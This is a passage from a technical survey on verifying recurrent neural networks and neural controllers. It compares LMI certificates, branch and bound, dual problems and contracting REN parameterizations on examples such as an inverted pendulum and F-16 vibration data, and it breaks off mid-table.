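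The same trade-off appears in incremental certificates. In *Development of a velocity form for a class of RNNs* (2025), each neuron has a parameter, and its incremental inequality holds globally when that parameter is zero. Raising the parameter relaxes the design conditions but shrinks the region where the inequality holds. *Recurrent neural network-based robust control systems with regional properties* (2025) shows that, under mild assumptions, such incremental conditions always have a solution on a small enough region.

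One can also build the region of attraction into the model instead of estimating it. *Learning Locally Stable Neural ODEs and Their Regions of Attraction* (Harting, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) does this for networks that output the state's rate of change. It trains a function V along with the network and corrects the network's output so that V changes at the rate −ω(x)(1 − V²), where ω is positive away from the equilibrium. V therefore falls wherever it is below 1 and stays constant where it equals 1, which makes the model's region of attraction exactly the set V < 1. How well this set describes the physical system depends on the quality of the fit.

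### Splitting the region into cases

In the earlier example of two ReLUs with the same input, the pair of lines left an error of 0.5. If we split the range at zero, both ReLUs equal x on the positive half and zero on the negative half. Each half gives a difference of exactly zero, so the difference is zero over the whole range.

Branch and bound repeats such splits until a bound proves the property on every part. A verifier can split the range of a neuron or the range of the state. Splitting k neurons can produce 2ᵏ cases. Cutting each side of a box in state space into eight gives 4,096 smaller boxes for four state variables and about a billion for ten. The verifier only needs to split where a bound fails, but in the worst case the number of cases grows exponentially with the number of neurons or state variables it splits.

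α,β-CROWN, the descendant of CROWN that Li and colleagues use for control problems, handles tens of thousands of boxes at once on a graphics processor. Li and colleagues describe two rules for choosing where to cut. One cuts the longest side of the box. The other multiplies each side's length by the size of the corresponding slope in the linear bound and cuts where the product is largest, since that is where the bound varies most.

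The verifier works on boxes, but sublevel sets usually have curved boundaries. Li and colleagues therefore check at every point of the surrounding box that if V(x) ≤ ρ, then V decreases and the next state also satisfies V ≤ ρ. Points outside the sublevel set meet this condition automatically. Requiring V to decrease on the whole box would often fail, because trajectories that start in the corners may diverge.

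### The pendulum study

*Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak, 2026) compared this approach with regional LMIs on an inverted pendulum. The pendulum weighs 0.15 kg and is 0.5 m long, and its motor is barely strong enough to hold it horizontal. The controller has two internal states and eight ReLU neurons.

They ran two tests. In the first, the torque disturbance is at most a tenth of the motor's limit, and the certificate has to prove a gain of at most 100 from the disturbance to the pendulum's angle and speed. In the second, an unknown component changes the motor's torque by up to 25%, and the certificate has to prove stability. The table gives the area of the certified region in the plane of angle and angular velocity, with the ratio to the LMI result in brackets. Times are in minutes, with training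 before the plus sign and verification after it:

| Method | Gain: area | Gain: time | Stability: area | Stability: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMI | 0.16 (1.0) | 0.03 | 0.80 (1.0) | 0.03 |
| α,β-CROWN, no training | 8.2 (51.2) | 9 | 6.0 (7.6) | 21 |
| α,β-CROWN, V trained | 10.8 (67.5) | 3 + 33 | 7.1 (8.9) | 7 + 99 |
| α,β-CROWN, V and controller trained | 12.5 (78.1) | 6 + 26 | 8.1 (10.2) | 19 + 96 |

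The first two rows use the same controller and the same quadratic V, so the increase from 0.16 to 8.2 comes entirely from how each method treats the nonlinearities. Because V is the same, the two regions also have the same shape, and the LMI region is about seven times smaller in every direction. The LMI already used local sectors for the pendulum's sine term and the motor's torque limit, with the best ranges from a grid search. Training V and the controller added another 52% in the gain test, which is modest compared with the 51-fold increase between the first two rows.

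Junnarkar and colleagues also tested the certificates with an attack that follows the gradient of the condition to look for a state and a disturbance that violate it. In the gain test, before training, the largest region in which the attack found no violation had an area of 8.2, the same as the certified region. The certified region for this V could therefore hardly be any larger, and the LMI had certified about 2% of the possible area. After they trained V and the controller, the attack found no violation up to an area of 13.1, while α,β-CROWN certified 12.5. The difference of about 5% combines the verifier's remaining slack with any violations the attack missed.

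The factor of 51 does not apply to LMIs in general. The LMI test could adjust the multipliers and the size of the region, but not V, which came from a controller design that ignored the torque limit. An LMI that also optimized V might have certified more. The comparison also depends on the loop having only four states, for which the LMI took about two seconds and α,β-CROWN took nine minutes on a fast graphics processor. Junnarkar and colleagues exclude a ball of radius about 0.03 around the equilibrium, and convergence inside it needs a separate argument.

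### Which neurons to split in a recurrent network

Because a recurrent network applies the same neurons at every time step, errors in the bounds accumulate over the sequence. If the bounds on a neuron's output are too wide at step 1, the recurrent weights carry the error into step 2 and widen the input ranges there. More of those ranges then cross zero, where the lines fit worst.

Lin and Hong (2026), in *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*, study networks that classify sequences. They want to prove that the class stays the same when every element of the sequence changes by at most ε. When the linear bounds fail to prove this, they pick a neuron whose input range at one time step crosses zero and consider its positive and negative inputs separately. They then recompute the bounds for all later steps in both cases.

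An example from their work shows why an early split can be enough. One neuron at step 1 has an input between −0.04 and 0.09, and another at step 2 has an input between −0.02 and 0.05. The correct class scores at least 0.18, but a rival could reach 0.21, so the proof fails. Splitting only the neuron at step 1 gives two cases. In one, the correct class scores at least 0.23 and the rival at most 0.19. In the other, the bounds are 0.27 and 0.17. The proof therefore succeeds without splitting the neuron at step 2.

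Lin and Hong choose which neurons to split by ranking those whose input range includes zero by an attribution score, an estimate of each neuron's contribution to the correct class's score. They split the top five in time order, so that each split also tightens the bounds on later steps. Splitting at zero makes the bounds on a ReLU exact. For tanh in gated networks, they choose the split point that minimizes the area between the upper and lower bounding lines, which need not be zero.

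They raised ε in steps of 0.001 until the linear bounds failed, and then checked whether splitting could complete the proof at that same ε. The table shows how often it did on images that the network reads as sequences:

| Time steps | ReLU, 16 neurons | tanh, 16 neurons | ReLU, 64 neurons | tanh, 64 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 24 of 43 | 35 of 50 | 32 of 50 | 30 of 50 |
| 12 | 16 of 47 | 34 of 50 | 26 of 50 | 15 of 50 |
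| 24 | 16 of 50 | 21 of 50 | 12 of 50 | 11 of 50 |
| 32 | 18 of 50 | 16 of 50 | 12 of 50 | 4 of 50 |

With 64 tanh neurons, the success rate drops from 60% at 8 steps to 8% at 32. The number of splits stays the same while the number of neurons that cross zero grows with the sequence, so each split removes a smaller share of the total error. A success in this table may also be a small improvement, since it means only that the certified ε rises by at least 0.001.

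More splits would recover more proofs, but each additional level of splitting can double the number of cases. These proofs also cover only a fixed number of steps. Proving stability over unlimited time still requires an invariant set, so the pendulum study used branch and bound to check V over a single step instead of following trajectories.

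## How the gap is measured: search, linear tests and dual problems

In the pendulum study, an attack on the certificates showed that the certified region could hardly be larger. Without such a check, we can't tell how loose a certified bound is. Measuring the gap requires a lower bound on the worst case, which a single pulse provided for the two-neuron network.

Simulating the model with a damaging input gives a lower bound on the model's own worst case. Finding a damaging activation with slopes in [0, 1] gives a lower bound on the worst case over the class of functions that the certificate covers. The second bound shows how much a better slope-based certificate could still gain, but the trained model, with its own activation, may behave much better.

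### Searching for the worst input

Hamelbeck and Schiffer compared certified bounds with two kinds of search on 100 recurrent tanh networks. The networks predict the water levels in three connected tanks from the inflows. The data consist of 1,000 simulated sequences of 100 steps each.

For each horizon N from 1 to 100, they unrolled the network into a feedforward network with N layers and bounded its Lipschitz constant with a diagonal multiplier, as in LipSDP. This constant limits how much the last output can change when the initial state and the N inputs change. The incremental gain instead compares whole output sequences, which can hide a sensitive step. Suppose the input changes by 4 and then 3, and the output changes by 5 and then 0. The ratio for the whole sequences is 1, but the first output changed by 1.25 times as much as the first input.

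The simpler search drew ten million random input sequences, added a small random perturbation to each and recorded the largest ratio. The other used gradient ascent, adjusting both the input sequence and its perturbation step by step to increase the ratio. Hamelbeck and Schiffer ran it from five random starting points and kept the largest ratio.

At horizon 1, the certified bound was less than 1% above the result of gradient ascent. The gap widened with the horizon and levelled off at about 30%. The constants were largest at horizon 1, where a change in the initial state acts directly on the output, then decreased and settled after about ten steps. A user who needs one bound for all horizons takes the largest, which comes from the short horizons, where the gap is smallest.

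Random sampling gave lower values than gradient ascent throughout, and it fell further behind as the sequences grew longer. Over 100 steps, the two most damaging input sequences are identical until shortly before the end, because earlier changes fade before they reach the last output. A random perturbation spreads its energy over all 100 steps, so most of that energy has little effect on the last output. Even in a linear model with one input per step and one output, the best of ten million random perturbations would typically reach only about half of the true sensitivity over 100 steps, compared with 98% over ten.

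Hamelbeck and Schiffer also tested whether known input limits tighten the bound. With all inputs between −1 and 1, they computed a range for every neuron at every step and used it to narrow the neuron's slope interval. This lowered the certified bound by only 1.1% on average. Tanh still reaches its maximum slope of 1 in any range that includes zero.

Hamelbeck and Schiffer attribute the 30% gap to approximation errors that accumulate over the steps, and consider an incomplete search unlikely. There is good reason to expect the slack in the certificate to grow somewhat with the horizon. At horizon 1 the search can choose the initial state freely, so it can give each neuron any slope that tanh has if the recurrent weight matrix is invertible. At later steps, only three inflows and the previous outputs steer the neurons, and many combinations of slopes that the certificate allows may never occur.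 But gradient ascent can stop at a local maximum, and five starts are few for a problem with about 300 inputs and as many perturbations. The true constant may therefore lie anywhere in the gap, so 30% is only an upper limit on the average slack.

The networks were also easy to certify. The training penalized recurrent weight matrices with a norm above 1 and stopped only once the norm was below 1. Since tanh never stretches a difference, two trajectories with the same input then move closer together at every step, and |x|² already works as a storage function. This rules out many stable models, for example

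x₁⁺ = tanh(0.5x₁ + 2x₂) and x₂⁺ = tanh(0.5x₂)

whose weight matrix has a norm of about 2.1. The result of 30% says little about the gap for such models.

### Trying every constant slope

Linear algebra also gives lower bounds. We replace the activation with a straight line φ(v) = kv and check the resulting linear model for every k from 0 to 1. All these lines belong to the class of functions with slopes in [0, 1], so if one of them makes the model unstable, as in Example A at k = 1, no certificate for the class can exist. The same test works for gains, and it showed that the dynamic slope bound of 1.698 for the two-neuron network could not be lowered for the class.

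It is tempting to treat a pass as a proof of stability. In 1949 Mark Aizerman conjectured that if a loop with one nonlinearity is stable for every straight line in a sector, it is stable for every function in that sector. In 1957 Rudolf Kalman proposed a more cautious version, which also requires the function's slopes to stay within the range of the stable lines. Both conjectures are false. In continuous time, Kalman's holds for up to three states. In discrete time it already fails with two, as Heath, Carrasco and de la Sen (2015), in *Second-order counterexamples to the discrete-time Kalman conjecture*, showed with this model:

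x₁⁺ = 0.5x₁ + 1.6x₂

x₂⁺ = φ(−1.2x₁ − 2x₂)

This is the loop with the factor α from the earlier sections, written with two states and with α = 1. With straight lines it is stable up to a slope of 1.087, so it passes the linear test for slopes in [0, 1]. But with φ(v) = min(v, 1), which a single ReLU with biases reproduces as 1 − ReLU(1 − v), it can repeat three states forever:

| Step | x₁ | x₂ | Neuron input v | Neuron output w | w/v |
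|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.218 | 1 | −2.262 | −2.262 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.709 | −2.262 | 2.472 | 1 | 0.404 |
| 2 | −2.764 | 1 | 1.317 | 1 | 0.759 |
| 3 | 0.218 | 1 | −2.262 | −2.262 | 1 |

The last column shows why the linear test does not detect the cycle. Each of the three ratios, held constant, would give a stable model. But the curve makes the ratio change with the input, and applying the three ratios in this order returns the state to its starting point.

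The cycle also attracts nearby trajectories, since a small deviation from it shrinks by 16.5% every three steps. Trajectories that start close to the origin return to it, because φ(v) = v there. Checking all constant slopes and then simulating small disturbances would not reveal the cycle.

Heath and colleagues note that loops of this type are stable if they pass the linear test and the activation is odd, as tanh is. This guarantee does not hold under a constant disturbance, because the shifted activation is no longer odd.

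Other loops fail with odd activations too. One of their examples is

y(k+1) = 1.8y(k) − 0.81y(k−1) − S·sat(y(k))

where sat cuts its input off at −1 and 1. With a straight line in place of sat, the loop is stable for every S below 3.61. With sat and S = 2.1, it can repeat the values 1.276, 1.032, −1.276 and −1.032 forever.

Other activations destabilize this loop at even lower slope limits. *Construction of Periodic Counterexamples to the Discrete-Time Kalman Conjecture* (2020) gives a procedure that constructs a destabilizing activation and the cycle it causes, provided the linear part satisfies a phase condition. For this loop, the procedure finds such an activation at a slope limit of 1.3028. Zames-Falb multipliers prove stability up to the same value, to four decimal places, so the bound for the class has practically no slack. The linear test gives a limit 2.8 times as high.

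### What a failed LMI leaves behind

When a solver reports that an LMI has no solution, it can also return a proof of that fact, which sometimes contains a damaging activation. Recall that the stability LMI asks for P and Λ such that

V(x⁺) − V(x) + 2wᵀΛ(v − w) < 0

for every pair (x, w) except zero. Suppose we have a list of such pairs with two properties:

- Adding up the matrices xxᵀ over the list gives the same result as adding up x⁺(x⁺)ᵀ.
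- For each neuron, the sum of w(v − w) over the list is zero or positive.

The first property keeps the total of V over the list unchanged after one step, whatever P is. The second makes the total of the multiplier terms non-negative for every allowed Λ. The sum of the left sides over the list is therefore never negative, so no P and Λ can satisfy the LMI.

Conversely, if the linear part is stable by itself and the LMI has no solution, then such a list exists by a duality theorem. A solver can find it because both properties are linear in the matrix H, which is formed by multiplying each stacked vector (x, w) by its own transpose and summing over the list. The conditions on H form the dual LMI, and the rank of H is the smallest number of pairs that can produce it.

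The dual solution for Example A, x⁺ = −0.5x − 1.3 ReLU(x), needs only one pair (x, w). With x = 1 and w = 5/13, the next state is −0.5 − 0.5 = −1, which has the same square as x. The sector condition holds because w lies between 0 and 1. The pair also specifies an activation, the line φ(v) = (5/13)v, with which the state alternates between 1 and −1 forever. The dual solution therefore correctly shows that some activations in the class do not give a stable system, but it is misleading about the model itself, which is stable with its ReLU.

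Gyotoku, Yuno and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Destabilizing Nonlinearities in Absolute Stability Analysis of Discrete-Time Feedback Systems*, extend this argument to any number of neurons that share one activation. They use doubly hyperdominant multipliers, which include comparisons between neurons. Suppose that H has rank one, so that it comes from a single pair (x, w). The dual LMI then requires wᵀQ(v − w) ≥ 0 for every doubly hyperdominant matrix Q. Choosing a Q that contains only the comparison of neurons i and j gives

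(wᵢ − wⱼ)(vᵢ − vⱼ − (wᵢ − wⱼ)) ≥ 0

and choosing a Q with a single diagonal entry gives wᵢ(vᵢ − wᵢ) ≥ 0. Plot the points (vᵢ, wᵢ) for all the neurons, together with the origin. The inequalities mean that the line through any two of these points has a slope between 0 and 1, and that neurons with equal inputs have equal outputs. Joining neighbouring points with straight segments, and continuing horizontally at both ends, therefore gives an activation in the class.

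With this activation, the neurons produce w when the state is x. Since x⁺(x⁺)ᵀ = xxᵀ, the next state must be x or −x. Gyotoku and colleagues rule out −x by requiring each entry of x⁺ to be zero or have the same sign as the corresponding entry of x. The model then stays at x, a non-zero equilibrium, so it does not always return to the origin.

If the next state is −x, the following step depends on the activation's values at −v, but the construction fixes its values only at the inputs v. For an odd activation, the values at −v are the negatives of those at v, so the state returns to x and alternates between x and −x forever, as in Example A. Gyotoku and colleagues prove a second theorem for odd activations but keep the sign condition because they look only for equilibria.

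Their first numerical example has two states and four neurons. The LMI has no solution and H has rank one, which gives the equilibrium (1.390, 1.034) and these points on the activation's graph:

| | Neuron 2 | Neuron 1 | Neuron 3 | Origin | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | −1.242 | −0.928 | −0.444 | 0 | 0.921 |
| Output | −0.058 | −0.051 | −0.051 | 0 | 0.015 |

The steepest segment has a slope of only 0.12, and the activation's output never exceeds 0.058 in magnitude. The simulated state returns to the origin from (−0.5, −0.5), but it stays at (1.390, 1.034) when started there, so that point is also an equilibrium. The printed matrix D has a norm above 1, which violates the theorem's conditions. The conclusion still holds, because substituting the equilibrium into the model confirms it directly, and the activation is flat enough to keep the model well-posed.

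No one would train a network with this activation, and the dual solution does not show whether the same loop is stable with tanh or ReLU. The linear test is more informative for tanh. With φ(v) = v, the state grows by a factor of about 3.6 per step. Tanh has slope 1 at zero, so a tanh network in this loop would also be unstable. In Example A, the same inference from the class to the trained activation would have been wrong.

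### Dual solutions that need several pairs

With a single neuron, the rank-one argument detects only instabilities that the linear test also detects. One pair (x, w) fixes one ratio k = w/v, and the state returns to x or −x under the line φ(v) = kv. The model with the three-step cycle passes the linear test, so its dual LMI has no rank-one solution, even though min(v, 1) prevents the model from settling. The dual LMI does have a higher-rank solution, built from the three states of the cycle. One step only reorders these states, so the sum of xxᵀ stays the same.

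A solution of higher rank is no proof of instability, however. The two-neuron model in Example C is stable for every r below 1, although its LMI fails from r = 0.707. At r = 0.8, a dual solution consists of two pairs:

| State | Slope w/v of both neurons | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.116 | (0.707, 0.707) |
| (0, 1) | 0.884 | (0.707, −0.707) |

Any quadratic V has the same total over the two states before and after the step, so the LMI has no solution. But neither next state is one of the original two, so the table does not describe a trajectory that goes on forever. If the solver returns a matrix H of rank two or more, the loop may be like Example C or like the model with the cycle, and the rank alone does not show which.

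A solution that fails the rank condition does not prove that no rank-one solution exists. The solution set of the dual LMI is convex, so the average of two rank-one solutions is also a solution, usually of rank two, and a solver may return it. Solver output is also approximate, so the computed rank depends on which small values are counted as zero. The safest check is to extract the candidate activation and state and substitute them into the model.

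Dynamic multipliers leave a similar gap. Proving that the Zames-Falb test is exact requires showing that if no multiplier exists, the loop is not stable for the whole class. Su and colleagues named this step as one of the obstacles to such a proof. Kharitenko and Scherer completed it for several copies of a loop with a joint activation. They showed that if no suitably scaled multiplier passes the test with a margin of ε, then some number of copies has a gain of at least 1/√(8ε). Their proof also uses duality and constructs the joint activation explicitly.

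A real model is a single copy, and Kharitenko's counterexample shows that this difference matters. He gave a certificate for a slope limit of 2, which Zames-Falb multipliers cannot reach, and wrote it in exact fractions to rule out rounding errors in the solver. The slack for the class is at most 0.03%, because his best certificate comes that close to the known onset of instability.

### Finding a bad starting state for a ReLU model

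A dual problem can also answer the question for the trained model if its constraints describe the trained activation exactly. *Stability Analysis of Feedback Systems with ReLU Nonlinearities via Semialgebraic Set Representation* (Nishinaka, Saeki and colleagues, 2024) does this for ReLU models in continuous time, where Ax + Bw is the state's rate of change. Its LMI uses the products of the non-negative quantities w and w − v, and the equalities w(w − v) = 0.

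Suppose the LMI has no solution and the dual matrix H has rank one, so it comes from a single pair (x, w). The dual conditions then require the product of any two entries of w and w − v to be non-negative. All these entries therefore have the same sign, and if they are negative, we can replace (x, w) with (−x, −w), which gives the same H. Then w ≥ 0, w ≥ v and w(w − v) = 0, so w = ReLU(v) exactly. This means w is the output of the model's own neurons at the state x, and we don't need to construct an artificial activation.

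The remaining condition says that no quadratic V falls at this state. This is possible only if the rate of change points directly away from the origin or is zero:

Ax + Bw = λx with λ ≥ 0

In a ReLU model without biases, multiplying the state by a positive number multiplies every signal by the same number. If the state's rate of change at a nonzero state x is λx with λ ≥ 0, a model started at x therefore stays on the ray through x. Its state at time t is e^(λt)x, so it never returns to rest.

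In one example with two states and five ReLUs, the dual solution gives the starting state (−0.628, −0.778). Only the second neuron is active at that point, and λ is 0.104, so the state doubles about every 6.7 units of time. The same model returns to the origin from (1, 1), so a simulation started there would have suggested stability.

When H has a higher rank, Nishinaka and colleagues add conditions that every genuine ray must satisfy. On a ray, the state's rate of change is λx. Multiplying x and w by λ gives another valid pair, and repeating this gives a third. The second-order problem puts the first two pairs in one larger matrix, the third-order problem adds the third, and linear equations relate the blocks. Each order keeps all genuine rays but may exclude solutions that satisfy the conditions only on average. The solver also minimizes the trace of the matrix to make a rank of one more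 likely.

Another example with two states and five ReLUs needed the third-order dual problem. The LMI had no solution, and neither the first-order nor the second-order dual solution had rank one. The third-order solution did, and it gave λ = 0.486 and the starting state (−0.183, 0.983), from which the state doubles about every 1.4 units of time. The matrix had grown from 7 to 21 rows.

Nishinaka and colleagues have no proof that the method finds a ray at some order whenever one exists. If the problem at some order has no solution at all, the model has no such ray, but it may still be unstable. For example, four ReLUs can reproduce x₁ and x₂ exactly, since ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x, and can turn a stable linear part into

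ẋ₁ = 0.1x₁ + x₂ and ẋ₂ = −x₁ + 0.1x₂

where ẋ is the rate of change of x. Every trajectory except the one at the origin spirals outwards and none follows a ray, so no order can produce a rank-one solution. A single simulation from almost any starting state would reveal the instability immediately.

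## What the gap does to trained models, and how to read a certified number

The methods so far try to certify a network after training. One can instead restrict training to models that already have a certificate. Training then cannot produce a stable model that the LMI cannot certify, whereas the earlier methods would return a failed proof or an inflated bound for it.

### Building the certificate into the weights

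During training the weights are unknown too, which makes the stability LMI non-convex. Revay and colleagues restore convexity for recurrent equilibrium networks (RENs), which are models in Lur'e form whose neurons may feed one another within a time step. They multiply the state equation by an invertible matrix E and the neuron equation by Λ:

E x(k+1) = F x(k) + G w(k) + input

Λ v(k) = K x(k) + L w(k) + input

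The original matrices are then A = E⁻¹F, B = E⁻¹G, C = Λ⁻¹K and D = Λ⁻¹L. The model is contracting if some matrix R makes the following block matrix positive definite:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | E + Eᵀ − R | −Kᵀ | Fᵀ |
| 2 | −K | 2Λ − L − Lᵀ | Gᵀ |
| 3 | F | G | R |

Every block is linear in the unknowns, so a solver could check the condition, but it would have to do so after every training step. Revay and colleagues avoid these checks by constructing a matrix that always meets the condition. For any square matrix X and any small ε > 0, the matrix XᵀX + εI is positive definite. They train X, compute this matrix, split it into blocks and recover the model's parameters from the blocks. Every X gives a contracting model, so gradient descent can change X without constraints.

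Take one state and one neuron, and suppose that X produces this matrix:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −0.4 | 0.5 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1 |

The last row gives F = 0.5, G = 0.4 and R = 1. The top-left entry gives E = (1 + 1)/2 = 1. The middle row gives K = 0.4 and, with L = 0, Λ = 0.4. The model is therefore x⁺ = 0.5x + 0.4φ(x). This is the one-neuron example for which the LMI certified the exact gain of 10. No X can produce 0.6 in place of 0.4, because the state would grow by 10% per step when φ(v) = v.

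Revay and colleagues also limit the incremental gain by adding terms to XᵀX so that the model satisfies the gain LMI for a γ the user chooses in advance.

Setting E = R turns the condition back into the original LMI. Apart from the small margin ε, the construction therefore covers exactly the models that the LMI with a diagonal static multiplier can certify. It excludes Example C at r = 0.8, which is contracting although no quadratic V can prove it. Every REN has a quadratic V that proves contraction, so no REN has this update rule, however many neurons it uses. An engineer using ordinary certification would train Example C and then see the test fail. If the engineer uses a REN instead, training ends at some other model with no failed test. The engineer sees at most a somewhat worse fit, which could equally come from noisy data or too few neurons.

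Gokhale and colleagues derive a similar construction for continuous-time networks of the form ẋ = −x + φ(Wx + input). Their formula is

W = 2√(1 − c) T S M − T²M²

where c is the contraction rate, T is diagonal with positive entries, M is positive definite and S never lengthens a vector. It yields exactly the weight matrices that satisfy their contraction LMI. For one neuron it gives every W up to 1 − c, which excludes nothing that contracts at rate c for all slopes in [0, 1]. With two neurons, it excludes the matrix with rows (0, 4) and (−4, 0). This matrix passes the well-posedness test, so the network has exactly one equilibrium for every input, but no quadratic V proves contraction. An image classifier that uses only the equilibrium could work with this matrix if it had another way to compute the equilibrium.

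### What the constraint costs in accuracy

Revay and colleagues trained RENs to predict the vibrations of an F-16 fighter jet on the ground, with a shaker mounted on one wing and three accelerometers on the structure. Each model had about 118,000 parameters. They then used gradient ascent to find the pair of inputs to which each model was most sensitive. The table shows their results for RENs whose neurons feed one another in a fixed order, without cycles. The error is the root-mean-square prediction error on test data, relative to the size of the signal:

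| Prescribed bound | 10 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 100 | none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest sensitivity found | 8.8 | 17.5 | 36.7 | 44.9 | 60.6 | 91.0 |
| Bound divided by sensitivity | 1.14 | 1.14 | 1.09 | 1.34 | 1.65 | – |
| Test error | 30.0% | 25.7% | 20.1% | 18.5% | 17.2% | 16.2% |

For bounds up to 40, the prescribed value is at most 14% above the sensitivity found, so these certificates are nearly exact. Training is probably part of the reason. Two neurons that cancel, as in Example B, can reach a bound of 10 with a true gain of only 2, while a single neuron can reach the same bound with a true gain of 10. If fitting the data requires a sensitive model, training favours the single neuron.

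The gap is wider at 60 and 100, and the table does not show why. The search may have missed the worst inputs, or the certificate may be loose. The gain LMI may also be able to prove a smaller value than the prescribed one for the finished weights. Solving it again after training would show how much of the gap comes from this.

Lowering the bound to 10 nearly doubles the error, mostly because low sensitivity itself limits accuracy rather than because the bound is conservative. Between the first two columns, the error falls by about half a percentage point for each unit of sensitivity found. The sensitivity found under the bound of 10 is 1.2 units below that limit, so closing the gap would reduce the error by about 0.6 points. This estimate is based on the trade-off among RENs, and an excluded model of the same sensitivity might have had a different error. A narrower model class can increase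 the error. When only contraction was required, an earlier robust network by the same group, which lacks the connections in D, had an error of 24%, compared with 16% for the REN.

The constraint can also help. With loose bounds, the RENs had slightly lower test errors than a similarly sized LSTM, a standard recurrent network. Under small input changes chosen to do damage, Revay and colleagues measured gains of 980 and 290 for two unconstrained networks and 37 and 8.6 for two RENs. On a second benchmark, with noisy training data, the RENs were typically about 1% as sensitive as an ordinary recurrent network. On these tasks, contraction reduced accuracy little or not at all, while a tight limit on the gain reduced it a lot.

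More recent work has mainly made such models faster. *R2DN* (Barbara, Wang and Manchester, 2025) replaces the REN's neurons with a deep feedforward network whose Lipschitz constant is at most 1. The linear part is constrained to have a gain below 1 from the network's output back to its input, so the small-gain test proves contraction. That test was crude for finished models, but the paper argues that it is less restrictive here because training adjusts both parts together. Training can absorb into the weights a helpful rescaling of the signals between the parts, which an analyst would otherwise have to search for.

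Training can also move linear terms from one part to the other. The small-gain test failed on this stable model in an earlier section, with a product of 2.26:

x₁⁺ = 0.5x₁ − 0.8 tanh(x₁)

x₂⁺ = 0.5x₂ + 0.8 tanh(x₁)

Let n(x₁) = x₁ − 2 tanh(x₁), whose slope always lies between −1 and 1. The same model is then

x₁⁺ = 0.1x₁ + 0.4n(x₁)

x₂⁺ = 0.5x₂ + 0.4x₁ − 0.4n(x₁)

The gain from n to x₁ is 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44, so the model passes.

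In Barbara and colleagues' experiments, the new models computed their outputs 14 to 46 times as fast as RENs. Their accuracy was similar overall, but slightly worse on the F-16 data and one image task, and better for an observer of a diffusion process. The experiments covered only contracting models without a prescribed gain, so they add no new evidence on how the bound compares with sensitivity.

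Gokhale and colleagues (2026) report 78.3% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 image benchmark with a network of 134,000 parameters. An older equilibrium network that also guarantees a unique solution reached 74.0% with 172,000. The newer network computes its weights from the input image, which may account for much of the improvement. All the networks in the comparison have built-in guarantees, so it does not show how much a guarantee reduces accuracy.

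### A neural controller that beats every linear one

A restricted class of neural controllers can still contain better controllers than a simpler class. Calafiore and El Ghaoui prove this for the unstable system x⁺ = 1.5x + u, where the control u must stay between −1 and 1 and the starting state is drawn uniformly from the same range. A controller is better if it gives a smaller expected sum of x² over all steps.

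The first action of a linear controller, even one with memory, is a constant plus a multiple of x. The multiple can be at most 1 in size if the action is to stay within the limit for every starting state. The best first action is u = −x, which leaves half the deviation, so the cost is at least 1/3 + 1/12, or 0.417. Two ReLUs can produce u = −sat(1.5x), which brings every state of size up to 2/3 to zero in one step and all the others in two, for a cost of 1/3 + 1/36, or 0.361. The neural controller also has the lower cost when a penalty ru² is included, as long as r is below 8/41.

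A sector bound could not have replaced the proof's exact calculation of the neural controller's cost. For states between −1 and 1, sat(1.5x) lies between 2/3 and 1 times its input, 1.5x. The lower end of this sector gives u = −x, the best linear controller without memory, whose cost is 0.444. A certificate based on this sector must also hold for that controller, so it cannot prove a cost below 0.444. This is above 0.417, so the certificate could not show that the neural controller beats all linear ones.

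In another example, Calafiore and El Ghaoui do use an LMI. Two leaky ReLUs that feed each other control the system x⁺ = 1.2x + u. The LMI proves that the total discounted cost is at most 1.3006x², where x is the starting state. The exact cost is 1.0744x², so the certified cost is 21% too high. Without the connections between the neurons, the certified cost is 1.3570x² and the exact cost is 1.0789x². The connections therefore reduce the certified cost by 4% but the exact cost by only 0.4%.

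### What a certificate allows one to conclude

A solution of the LMI proves the property for the model whose matrices appear in it, regardless of how the weights were found. A controller trained with a heuristic method therefore needs no further justification once it passes.

A failed LMI does not by itself prove that a model is unstable, since Example A is stable and its LMI still fails. A solver timeout is even weaker evidence of instability.

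If two valid methods give different bounds for the same model, the lower one is simply the better bound. The same reasoning does not apply to two different models. Suppose an engineer has to choose between these:

Model 1: x⁺ = 0.5x + 0.4(ReLU(x) − ReLU(x)) + d

Model 2: x⁺ = 0.5x + 0.3 ReLU(x) + d

| | Certified gain, diagonal static multiplier | True gain |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 10 | 2 |
| Model 2 | 5 | 5 |

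The model with the lower certified number amplifies disturbances two and a half times as much as the other, so choosing it would be a mistake. It would be just as wrong a choice for robustness to small input changes, because the true incremental gains are also 2 and 5.

Ranking two models by gain also requires a lower bound, found by search. If a search finds a lower bound of 4.9 for Model 2, its gain is between 4.9 and 5, but Model 1's could be anything up to 10, so either model could have the larger gain. Comparing the two identical neurons lowers Model 1's upper bound to very nearly 2, which shows that Model 2 has the larger gain.

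The same check can be applied to the F-16 results. The REN with a prescribed bound of 60 has an incremental gain of at most 60, while the search found a sensitivity of 60.6 for the REN with a bound of 100. The first is therefore provably less sensitive, but the guaranteed difference is only 0.6. For RENs that allow cycles between neurons, the search found a sensitivity of only 57.9 at a bound of 100. This is below 60, so the order remains unproven.

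### Trajectories that meet but never settle

A certificate also proves only the property in its statement. An incremental certificate shows that the difference between any two trajectories with the same input goes to zero. It is tempting to conclude that the model comes to rest when the input is zero. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* gives a counterexample:

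x(k+1) = 0.5 x(k) + b + β(k) x(k)

Here b is a constant that the network produces from its bias, and β(k) is an uncertain gain that equals 0.2 at even steps and 0.1 at odd steps. The LMI has a solution, and any difference between two trajectories shrinks by a factor of 0.7 or 0.6 at each step. With b = 1, two trajectories that start at 0 and 10 develop like this:

| Step | 0 | 4 | 8 | 20 | 21 | 22 |
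|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First trajectory | 0 | 2.27 | 2.67 | 2.76 | 2.93 | 2.76 |
| Second trajectory | 10 | 4.04 | 2.98 | 2.76 | 2.93 | 2.76 |

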